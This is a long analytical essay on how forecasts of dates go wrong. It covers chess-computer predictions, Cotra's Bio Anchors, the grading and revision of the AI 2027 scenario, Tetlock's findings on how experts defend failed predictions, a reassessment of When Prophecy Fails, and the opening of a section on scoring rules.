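A forecaster who noticed this could have made a much better prediction. Belle had a rating of about 2,250 in 1983, and Kasparov's in 1997 was about 2,800. If each extra step of lookahead adds 200 points, a computer would have to look nearly three steps further ahead than Belle to match Kasparov. Each step takes about six times as much calculation, so the computer would need to be around 130 times faster. That is seven doublings, which would take until 1997 if computer speed doubled every two years. The exact match is partly luck, since doubling every 18 months would give 1993 or 1994. But both dates are far closer to the actual one than 1968, and both come from a model in which playing strength depends mainly on computer speed.

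Simon and Newell arguably got only the timing wrong. Deep Blue did use heuristics. Its designers worked with grandmasters to teach it what a good position looks like, using about 8,000 features, and it looked further ahead in lines of play that seemed important. If Simon and Newell's core model was just that a computer could beat people by searching through moves with the help of chess knowledge, the model was right and the date was off by 29 years.

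However, Simon and Newell expected more than this from a chess champion. In another 1958 paper, written with Clifford Shaw, they suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human thought. Deep Blue could only play chess. If it had won by solving problems as people do, its methods should have helped computers with many other tasks that people find easier than chess, but they mostly didn't. The forecast is therefore better described as wrong about the means, though right that a computer would win.

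The selective approach eventually worked. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. But AlphaZero had learned which moves were promising by playing millions of games against itself, whereas Simon and Newell had expected programmers to supply the rules of thumb.

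## Were forecasts of advanced AI wrong about the date or about the model?

Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2050s, but AI has progressed much faster than the report assumed. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario, has AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Until recently, progress was somewhat slower than the scenario assumed.

Neither event has happened, so nobody can yet measure the error in either date. The earlier steps that each forecast predicted are easier to check. They suggest that Cotra's date was too late mainly because of a rate error, although her model also left out a cause that now seems to matter. AI 2027 has changed its model several times along with its dates, and in November 2026 it could not identify which part of the model had failed.

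### How Bio Anchors reached the 2050s

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI. Nobody knew, so she used comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One is based on the human brain, and another on all the calculations animals' brains performed during evolution. She gave each comparison a weight and combined them.

Next, she forecast *effective computation*, the computation a developer can afford multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. It grows when developers spend more, chips get cheaper, or researchers find ways to train an equally good system with fewer calculations. The forecast date is the year when effective computation reaches the amount needed.

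Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10²³ calculations. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander puts the gap that remained at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a trillion-fold. If effective computation grows g-fold a year, closing that gap takes

years = 12 / log₁₀ g

| Yearly growth | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6x, as Cotra expected | 22 | 2042 |
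| 8.3x, correcting only the figure for algorithms | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7x, the actual rate | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's full calculation was more complicated and gave a later date. Alexander gives its median as 2053, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives it as 2050. But the table shows how much the date depends on the growth rate. The amount of computation needed matters less. With growth of 3.6x a year, an AGI that needed 1,000 times less computation than Cotra thought would arrive only about five years sooner.

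### Where did the wrong rate come from?

Cotra put algorithmic progress at 30% a year instead of about 200%, and that underestimate accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall in her growth rate, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems and found that the best system of 2019 needed about 44 times less computation than a 2012 system to do equally well. The computation needed had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this rate because many researchers had worked directly on that narrow task, while nobody could yet practise on an AGI. Her adjustment explains about 30% of the error in the rate for algorithms, and the other 70% was already in the evidence. Alexander says that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks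 than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system was an easy task.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had "spent time on the wrong things".

Alexander took the corrected growth rates from John Crox, who in 2025 compared Tom Davidson's 2023 model with data from the research group Epoch AI. Davidson's model kept Cotra's approach but added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

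When Crox put the corrected growth rates into Davidson's model, the date for full automation of the economy moved from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox also judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which implied that full automation would take about 5,000 times less effective computation than Davidson had assumed. The two changes together gave late 2028. Crox's final scenarios, which allow for slower growth in spending, averaged 2030.

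So measured growth rates explain only about half of the move. The rest depends on the 2.5%, a rough judgement that Crox thought could be anything from 1% to 10%. Both corrections change the numbers but not the causes, so this is still mostly a rate error. But 2030 is itself a forecast, so when Alexander calls Cotra's date twenty years too late, he is comparing it with what forecasters now expect.

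### Was the method unsound?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole method and expected AGI before the 2050s, whether or not she was right about current techniques. He thought that if current techniques were going to take that long, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander accepts that this reasoning pointed in the right direction, although current techniques seem to be succeeding early.

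Predicting AGI "before the 2050s" is less risky than predicting a yearly growth rate, and people could do so for many different reasons. Still, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median forecast. If AGI arrives by then, that will be strong evidence in favour of anyone who gave such early dates a much higher probability.

A reply to Alexander on the forum LessWrong defends Yudkowsky's objection to the method. A chain of rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of about two, because some of the errors cancel out. With five such guesses, the typical total error is a little under fivefold. But one guess with no connection to reality can ruin the result. The reply's example is the evolutionary anchor, in which nematode worms account for more than 90% of the calculations. Alexander says the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and removing them hardly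 changes the date. The reply's author answers that absurd figures at both ends are a reason to distrust the ones in the middle.

Similar forecasts give this objection some support. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Hans Moravec used a comparison with the brain in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same general approach in about 2000 and got the late 2020s. The method has given dates from 2010 to the 2050s, so the date it gives depends mostly on the other inputs.

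The reply also argues that AI sped up for a reason missing from Cotra's model. Reasoning models released since 2024 use more *test-time compute*, the computation spent on producing an answer. The reply estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about 100 times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks the effect is probably too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude. A commenter who partly defends Cotra adds that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

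One could test the model by comparing what AI systems can do with the effective computation used to train them. If systems since 2024 do better than the model predicts from their effective computation, it left out a cause. But almost any improvement in method can count as algorithmic progress, which is part of effective computation. A forecaster could then record the arrival of reasoning as faster growth in effective computation, and no result would count against the model. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind AI 2027, wrote in August 2026 that treating training computation as the single measure that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught".

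Davidson's feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, is a clearer omission from Cotra's model. AI had hardly begun to do this when Alexander wrote his review, so the omission could not explain much of the error. But if AGI comes in the next few years because AI did a large part of the research, correcting Cotra's growth rates will not fully fix her forecast.

### How do the authors of AI 2027 grade it?

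*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, in which a fictional American company automates its programming, then its research, and creates superhuman AI by the end of 2027.

*AI 2027* gives 2027 as its authors' most likely year, but they thought a later date more likely than not. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing and 2028 when they published, and his co-authors' medians were later still. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. Lifland gives a similar account in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The authors said this before any of their dates had passed, so it is not an excuse made up after a miss.

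To grade the scenario, the authors estimate a *pace of progress*, which is how fast reality is moving compared with the story. For example, the scenario has the leading AI company's valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so on this measure reality moved at about a third of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives these results, among others:

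| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall estimate of the pace is about 65%. It is based on averaging over categories, such as computing power and revenue, which gave figures between 58% and 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%, depending on the type of average, but computing power would have dominated that result because it was the subject of seven of the 15 predictions.

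The choice matters because the new predicted dates depend on the pace. In the scenario, the takeoff to superintelligence begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after 32 months, in December 2027. At 58% it would begin in April 2028, and at 84% in May 2027.

A single pace also hides large differences between measures. The scenario depends on AI accelerating AI research, so one of the most important measures is *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of an AI company's own researchers or programmers. The newsletter Second Thoughts points out that uplift was only 17% of the predicted level in the authors' own grading, and that the 65% mostly reflects indirect measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. Someone from the AI 2027 side replied in a comment that revenue later rose above the prediction.

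In February 2026, this looked more like a fault in the core model than a uniform delay. Computing power and revenue were growing roughly as expected, but AI was not speeding up research nearly as much as forecast. However, the forecasters attributed most of the shortfall to having overestimated uplift at the start of 2025. Direct measurements were also scarce, so the 17% was a weak reason to reject the model.

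By August, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. It also found no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring computing power a priority, as it does in the scenario in mid-2026. The scenario was about right on technology, putting Chinese systems six months behind when they were roughly seven. A slower pace could explain the missing merger until about November, when events from June 2026 would be due at 75% of the scenario's pace. If the projects remain separate after that, the scenario was wrong about how a government would respond to AI, and correcting the rate of technical progress would not fix that error.

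### How have the authors' dates moved?

The authors' dates first moved later and then earlier:

| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | 2027 likely | 2027 likely |

The rows don't all refer to the same event. Kokotajlo's April 2025 date is for an "intelligence explosion", and Lifland's is for a superhuman coder. The next three rows are for an *automated coder*, AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The November dates are for a *superhuman AI researcher*, AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder than the automated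 coder, so in November the forecasters moved their dates earlier by more than the table shows. In August, Kokotajlo had given the superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

Over eight months in 2025, Lifland's median forecast moved about two years later. He and his colleagues had rebuilt the model. The passing of time can't explain the shift, because he had given a superhuman coder little chance of arriving in those months. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that the new version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, and that the remodelling changed their views more than new evidence did. In particular, they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

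The AI 2027 forecasters changed their core model, so the April 2025 version had more than a timing problem. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* had already objected that the research behind the scenario only seemed rigorous. The forecasters also found an error in a graph they had published. The length of programming tasks that AI could do had grown at 66% of the pace shown in the graph, but at 104% of the pace in a typical trajectory from the model.

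In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, mainly because the time horizon measured by METR was growing faster. Kokotajlo now thought the horizon was doubling every four months instead of five and a half.

Kokotajlo also changed the time horizon, at an 80% success rate, at which the model assumes an automated coder will arrive. He lowered it from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from the AI company Anthropic, had impressed him. With the horizon doubling every four months, this brings the date forward by about six months. The threshold is harder to check than the doubling time, which METR can measure, because nobody will know the right threshold until an automated coder exists.

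### What changed besides the date?

In August 2026, the authors made three changes that affect how easily others can test the forecast.

They added two ways of predicting the automated coder, based on coding uplift and on revenue. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programming. In the simplest version of this method, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x, which give

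months until automated coder = 5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] ≈ 21

or about May 2028. This makes the forecast easier to test, because it implies an uplift of 3x by January 2027. The threshold also has a clearer meaning than a time horizon of one year or three. But people disagree widely about the current uplift:

| Current uplift | Basis | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | Low end of a METR study that METR thought biased downwards | Spring 2030 |
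| 2x | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4x | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |

The forecasters felt somewhat more confident because the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave similar dates. Kokotajlo called the methods independent, but the same people chose the numbers for all three, and all three feed into the same larger model. Agreement among the methods therefore can't reveal a mistake they share. The forecasters acknowledged that they might have chosen numbers that confirmed their existing views, though they had mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

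The second change was to the grading. They dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025 because these were old. That is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it removes the programming test, where progress had been far behind the forecast. The rise from 65% to 70–90% therefore partly reflects a different set of measures. They also wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of public interest in AI, where their forecast had its largest error. A replacement might well be better, but they would be choosing it after seeing the first one fail. Reporting results on the old set of measures alongside the new one would solve both problems.

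Finally, they said their dates would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, since the published notes implied that the dates allowed for government restrictions, but some of the authors had not been allowing for them. Stating the condition is an improvement, but it also makes the dates harder to refute. If 2027 ends without a superhuman researcher, they can blame any regulation or voluntary delay, and they are themselves campaigning for a pause.

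The 1976 fusion planners handled a similar problem by giving a date for each level of funding. The AI Futures Project could give a date for each degree of slowdown, since its August model can simulate policies that limit computing power. The project would also need to define a slowdown in advance.

### The surprise of November 2026

In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7x, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. This speedup was the main reason they moved their forecast dates earlier, less than a year after they had moved them later because they expected AI to speed up progress less.

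The August model had not predicted that AI would speed up progress by 1.7x or more by November. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave this less than a 4% chance. If someone had 80% confidence in that version, and a rival model gave the same event a 20% chance, seeing the event happen should lower their confidence in Kokotajlo's version to about 44% or less.

In one new forecast, Lifland and colleagues kept the August model but discarded every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. This calculation is correct if the model's structure is right and only its numbers were uncertain, but so few simulations matched that the structure is in doubt too. The team therefore also used simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They considered both wrong numbers and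 missing causes as explanations for the model's failure, but reached no strong conclusion.

The surprise is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. At the low end, the same calculation attributes only about 1.2x to AI, which would be much less of a problem for the August model. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the investigation, takes the evidence seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she judges that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

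A November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024) suggests another cause of the acceleration in AI progress. OpenAI and Anthropic may have had the same one-time speed-up at different times. OpenAI's rate of progress on a combined index of benchmarks roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new rate. If AI is driving the acceleration instead, progress should keep getting faster.

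The arrival date may not settle this disagreement, because one of the simple extrapolations assumes no further acceleration and still predicts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If one arrived that year, the forecast date would be right, but people would have to look at the rate of progress beforehand to see whether the feedback loop had produced it.

### Did other forecasters expect progress too late?

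Most forecasters seem to have underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

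Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors could be. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and reach 97% in 2030. AI had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

He attributes his early errors partly to not knowing whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends, which is a rate error. His forecast about unsolved mathematics had a deeper fault. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027, partly because he thought finding new ideas would be much harder for AI than solving difficult problems with known answers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, which Todd thinks is probably right, though full validation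 could take years. The median forecast for such a result in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054.

Forecasters also expected some progress too early. The AI Futures Project reports that participants in another survey expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%. The same group underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Forecasters can therefore expect benchmark progress too early while expecting the business growth it is supposed to predict too late.

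Some apparent errors may also disappear with better measurements. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she felt that this was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% confidence interval for that figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that estimate alone could not show that her forecast was wrong.

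Expert surveys are also difficult to grade because the answers vary with the wording of the questions. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AGI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also changed greatly when respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year instead of the year that matched a given probability. Such medians are a poor baseline for measuring how far experts' dates have moved.

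### Do institutions set the pace?

Forecasters could be right about AI's abilities and still be wrong about when those abilities will change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so fast progress on benchmarks isn't evidence against their view. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

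Data from inside AI companies supports the second point. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the lengths of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI and Google with those in AI 2027. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's figures were 111 and 114 times too high. If task lengths double every four months, a constant 111-fold gap is equivalent to a delay of about 27 months. But Naam found that the gap was growing, which a fixed delay can't explain.

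If both Naam and METR are right, AI can speed up research considerably while completing only fairly short tasks on its own. That would count against the version of the AI Futures model that predicts automation from time horizons, even if its date turned out to be accurate. But it would not show that institutions are the obstacle, because AI may be worse at messy work than at benchmarks.

The absence of large effects on economic growth and employment is also only weak evidence that institutions set the pace. Todd notes that most forecasters, including those who expected rapid progress in AI, had not expected such effects by now, so their absence does little to show which side was right.

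A better test would compare organisations that have access to the same AI systems. If institutions determine how quickly companies benefit from AI, companies that reorganise their work should gain much more than similar companies that don't, and the gains should appear gradually even after AI can do the necessary tasks reliably. If capability determines the speed, most companies should gain soon after AI can do those tasks. Supporters of the institutional view would also have to say how long they expect the delay to last. Otherwise, they could attribute any slow adoption to institutions and any fast adoption to institutional change.

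## How do forecasters respond when their dates pass?

Experts whose predictions fail tend to keep more confidence in their views than their own earlier answers justify. The best evidence comes from *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock questioned experts on politics and economics for almost 20 years. One of the experts' standard explanations for a failed prediction was that only the timing was off.

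### How far did political experts change their minds?

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or gave advice on politics and economics for a living, including journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. They forecast events such as whether Quebec would secede from Canada, typically by rating the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives the number of predictions as about 28,000. A passage quoted in ayjay's *the dismal performance* (2010) gives 82,361, about three times as many, probably because it counts each outcome separately.

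To study how experts changed their minds, Tetlock asked some of them three further questions in advance: how likely their own view of the situation was to be right, how likely the predicted outcome was if that view was right, and how likely that outcome was if the main rival view was right instead. For a missed date, the answers are the starting confidence, F and r, which are all the inputs to the blame formula. Tetlock could therefore calculate how much each expert's confidence should change and compare this with how much it did change.

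He also sorted the experts by how they thought. *Hedgehogs* apply one big idea to everything, while *foxes* combine many smaller ones and are more willing to consider the case for other outcomes. When a result surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs by about 19%, according to Collins in *Expert Political Judgment*. In some exercises, hedgehogs revised their beliefs in the wrong direction.

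In the airliner example with F = 0.9 and r = 0.3, confidence in the core model should fall from 80% to 36% after the missed date. Someone who made 59% of that change would stop at 54%, and someone who made 19% of it would stop at 72%. Both would still think the model was probably right.

Many experts also misremembered their forecasts, claiming to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they had. Foxes did this less than hedgehogs. An expert who said 10% but remembers saying 50% has little reason to change anything.

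### The seven defences

Tetlock catalogued the ways in which experts defended the thinking behind a failed prediction, which he called *belief system defenses*. CXO Advisory, in a summary of the book, mentions bad timing, close calls and bad luck. The full list has seven, and the airliner forecaster could use any of them:

| Defence | The airliner forecaster's version |
|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | I assumed prompt approval, and regulators were slow |
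| An outside shock intervened | A recession stopped airlines from buying planes |
| It almost happened | One company would have made it if its main investor had stayed |
| Only the timing was off | Electric airliners are still coming |
| The subject is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast aviation |
| It was the right mistake to make | Airports are better off preparing too early than too late |
| Something unlikely happened | I said 90%, and this was the other 10% |

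An expert who uses the timing defence says that the event will still happen and that their account of the forces behind it is sound. Someone who had predicted Quebec's secession could say that the province is still moving towards leaving Canada. This defence is easier to make than most of the others. If an expert blames a recession, other people can check whether there was one, but an expert can say "not yet" without naming any obstacle. Saying "not yet" is also a new forecast, since nobody can know that an event is merely late until it happens.

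Some of the defences contradict each other. For example, a forecaster who says that nobody can predict aviation has no grounds for saying that electric airliners are still coming.

Hedgehogs used the defences more than foxes did. Experts also used them more when a prediction they had been very confident in failed, but the timing defence is weakest when the forecaster was nearly certain of the date.

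### How often should the timing defence be true?

Tetlock accepted that experts' defences of failed forecasts can be correct, since recessions do happen and some predicted events do arrive late. To find out whether experts used these defences impartially, he looked at those whose predictions had come true. They had as much reason to consider luck as those whose predictions had failed, but they seldom said that they had almost been wrong or had only been lucky with the timing.

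This is a good test, but even unbiased forecasters would not blame timing and credit luck equally often. Suppose 100 forecasters each have 80% confidence in a core model, with F = 0.9 and r = 0.3 as before, and that these probabilities are accurate:

| | Planes by 2020 | No planes by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72 | 8 |
| Model wrong | 6 | 14 |

Of the 22 forecasters who miss, eight have the right model, so the timing defence is true for 36% of them. Of the 78 who succeed, six (about 8%) are lucky. Forecasters could therefore blame timing for misses several times as often as they credit luck for successes without being biased. But if all 22 say that only the timing was off, 14 of them are wrong, and if none of the 78 mentions luck, six are taking credit they haven't earned.

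### Can it be rational to hold on?

A forecaster can be right to change their mind only slightly after a missed date, even though this may look stubborn. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that people can rationally keep a belief after contrary evidence if the belief was strong and a side assumption was weak. Suppose someone is 95% sure of the core model for electric airliners but gives only a 30% chance that all the side assumptions behind a 2020 arrival date will hold. If the planes could not arrive by then under any other model, the missed date should lower that person's confidence only to 93%.

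The argument also requires that some other side assumption would explain the failure well. Gershman thinks people readily supply one, because they expect events to have a few causes that work reliably. In an experiment by Schulz and Sommerville, four-year-olds saw a cause that produced its effect only some of the time. They inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than that the effect occurred by chance. A forecaster with the same habit will tend to suppose that an unseen obstacle is delaying the technology.

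The rival explanation is *motivated reasoning*, in which people believe an excuse because they want it to be true. Gershman concedes that motivated reasoning can explain many of the same findings, and that it is unresolved whether people are rational in this way. He also accepts that reasoning correctly from strong starting beliefs can lead to preposterous conclusions.

One way to separate the two is to vary how good the excuse is and see whether beliefs change with it. Dorfman and colleagues did this in 2018 with a game in which people chose between two mines in search of gold. Some players knew that a tycoon would sometimes replace a mine's contents with gold, and others that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks, but nobody knew when this was happening. Players who found rocks could blame the bandit but not the tycoon, so rocks were better evidence about the mine in the tycoon's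 version. Players learned more from bad results in that version, as the rational account predicts. Across the whole experiment, however, they learned more from good results than from bad ones, so the quality of the excuse may not fully explain what they learned.

Another test is whether people avoid information. Eil and Rao told people how they compared with others in intelligence and attractiveness. The participants discounted bad news more than good news, which might only mean that they doubted its source. But those who believed they ranked near the bottom were willing to pay not to learn their true rank, and someone who merely doubts a result has little reason to pay to avoid it. Likewise, a forecaster who sincerely blames slow regulators should be glad to learn how many applications the regulators have received.

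A third test would use people with nothing at stake. If they accept the same probabilities as the forecaster and see the same evidence, they should change their minds by the same amount. A forecaster who consistently changes their mind less than these people do is probably protecting a reputation.

Tetlock's results already count against a purely rational explanation. Experts who thought the side assumptions were weak could have given the outcome a low probability, and Bayes' rule would then have required only a small change. The 19% is measured against that requirement, so weak side assumptions that the experts admitted beforehand can't explain it. The results also count against the explanation that experts learned something afterwards that justified a smaller change, such as news of an unforeseeable shock. Such news should sometimes have made the successful experts less confident too, and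 they rarely said that it had.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, was for decades the standard account of how people cope with a missed date. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She predicted that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to be believers.

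The saucers failed to arrive by several deadlines that night. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, committed members kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had made little effort to do before. Festinger used the case to support his theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts, and try to reduce that discomfort.

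Festinger's papers became available to researchers in early 2025, according to the history website Bunk. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) uses them and magazines from Festinger's time to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it.

He first disputes how the group behaved before the date. Martin's follower Charles Laughead sent an announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says that no publication seems to have printed it, but a magazine did in September 1954. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". The book also classifies similar conversations differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book counts this as part of a period with little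 recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier appointed time, she spent an hour and a half with an Air Force sergeant, and the book presents this as an example of vigorous recruiting.

Kelly also finds that the belief did not last. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no sign of organised recruitment. Martin soon told a magazine editor that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later attracted new followers, who collected her teachings in 24 volumes. These contain no defence of the prophecy or of the message that explained its failure.

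The psychologists may have helped produce the behaviour they reported. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He then returned, apparently ecstatic, and said his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message calling off the flood. Two other observers told the group about strange experiences that had drawn them to it, and Martin took their stories as independent confirmation.

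*Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (SocraticGadfly, 2025) quotes a report in The Debrief that not everyone thinks these arguments completely overturn the study. It is harder to establish that the authors lied than that they interfered, but interference is enough to spoil the case as evidence of how believers behave when left alone.

Part of the story still holds. Kelly accepts that members acted as if their beliefs were true for up to several days after the flood failed to come. Martin's followers also shifted the date, gathering to sing carols on Christmas Eve in the hope that the saucers would arrive late. And Martin and the Laugheads continued to believe in messages from extraterrestrials. Kelly doesn't count this as persistence, because the book was about the prophecy, and many people in their circles held such beliefs anyway. But it matters for the question of timing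 errors, because they gave up the forecast and still trusted its supposed source. Within two years, Martin had stopped giving dates that could be missed and was telling a newspaper that nobody could know the hour of a cataclysm.

The claim that failure leads to more recruiting has little support elsewhere. Hardyck and Braden found no such effect in a Pentecostal group in 1962, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed prophecies harmed recruitment. In a review, Kelly argues that failed prophecies often destroy religious movements, and that scholars have overlooked this because surviving groups are easier to study. An influential earlier review offered five examples of survival, but two of those groups fell apart immediately, one lost a great many members, and nobody can verify what became of another.

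Technology forecasters leave a similarly uneven record. A company that still promises robotaxis can keep explaining its missed dates to shareholders, while a company that gave up and closed no longer explains its own. Anyone who studies only the available explanations will therefore overestimate how often forecasters stick with a forecast after its date passes.

### Do technology forecasters behave the same way?

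Tetlock's experts mostly forecast politics and economics, so the figures of 59% and 19% can't be assumed to hold for engineers. Technology forecasters often have yearly measurements of cost or performance, which make a failing model harder to ignore. But many work for the companies whose products they are predicting, and some are using the predicted date to raise money. The studies are a reason to suspect the timing defence in technology too, but not to assume that a particular forecaster is using it dishonestly.

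Direct evidence is scarce. A 2025 study by Tetlock and colleagues in *Risk Analysis* examined how people update their beliefs in debates about AI risk, but changing one's mind in a debate is different from doing so after a missed date. In Kreling's follow-up of a 1969 Delphi study, technology forecasters looked back on their own predictions. Many expressed disillusionment, which suggests they were not defending their dates.

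Rodney Brooks volunteered in his scorecards that his forecast about electric car sales, though right, had been far too optimistic. Tetlock seldom heard such admissions from experts whose forecasts had come true. Brooks conceded less about driverless taxis, objecting that Waymo's cars sometimes had remote help. That objection may be fair, but it also helped him defend his forecast.

The AI 2027 forecasters come closest to providing the information Tetlock's comparison needs, because their August 2026 model gave a probability for the speed-up in AI research that surprised them in November. But the comparison also needs their confidence in the model before and after the surprise, and the probability they would have given the speed-up under a rival model. Elon Musk's robotaxi forecasts provide even less, because they give dates without probabilities.

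These cases are also a biased sample. Brooks and the AI 2027 forecasters chose to grade themselves in public, and people who do that are probably more willing than most to admit mistakes. To study this properly, researchers would ask a broad group of technology forecasters Tetlock's three questions before their dates, and have them estimate the probability of each likely excuse. They would ask everyone again after the dates had passed, including forecasters whose technologies had arrived on time.

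## How can a forecast of a date be scored?

A scoring rule turns a forecaster's stated probabilities and the outcome into a number. In this section the number is a penalty, so lower is better. If everyone agrees on the rule before the date, a forecaster can't decide afterwards that five years late was close enough.

### Rules that reward exaggeration

Penalizing a forecast by the gap between the stated probability and the outcome rewards people for claiming more certainty than they have. Suppose that in 2010 someone was 70% sure that electric airliners would arrive by 2020. The outcome counts as 1 if they arrive by then and 0 if they don't. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30.

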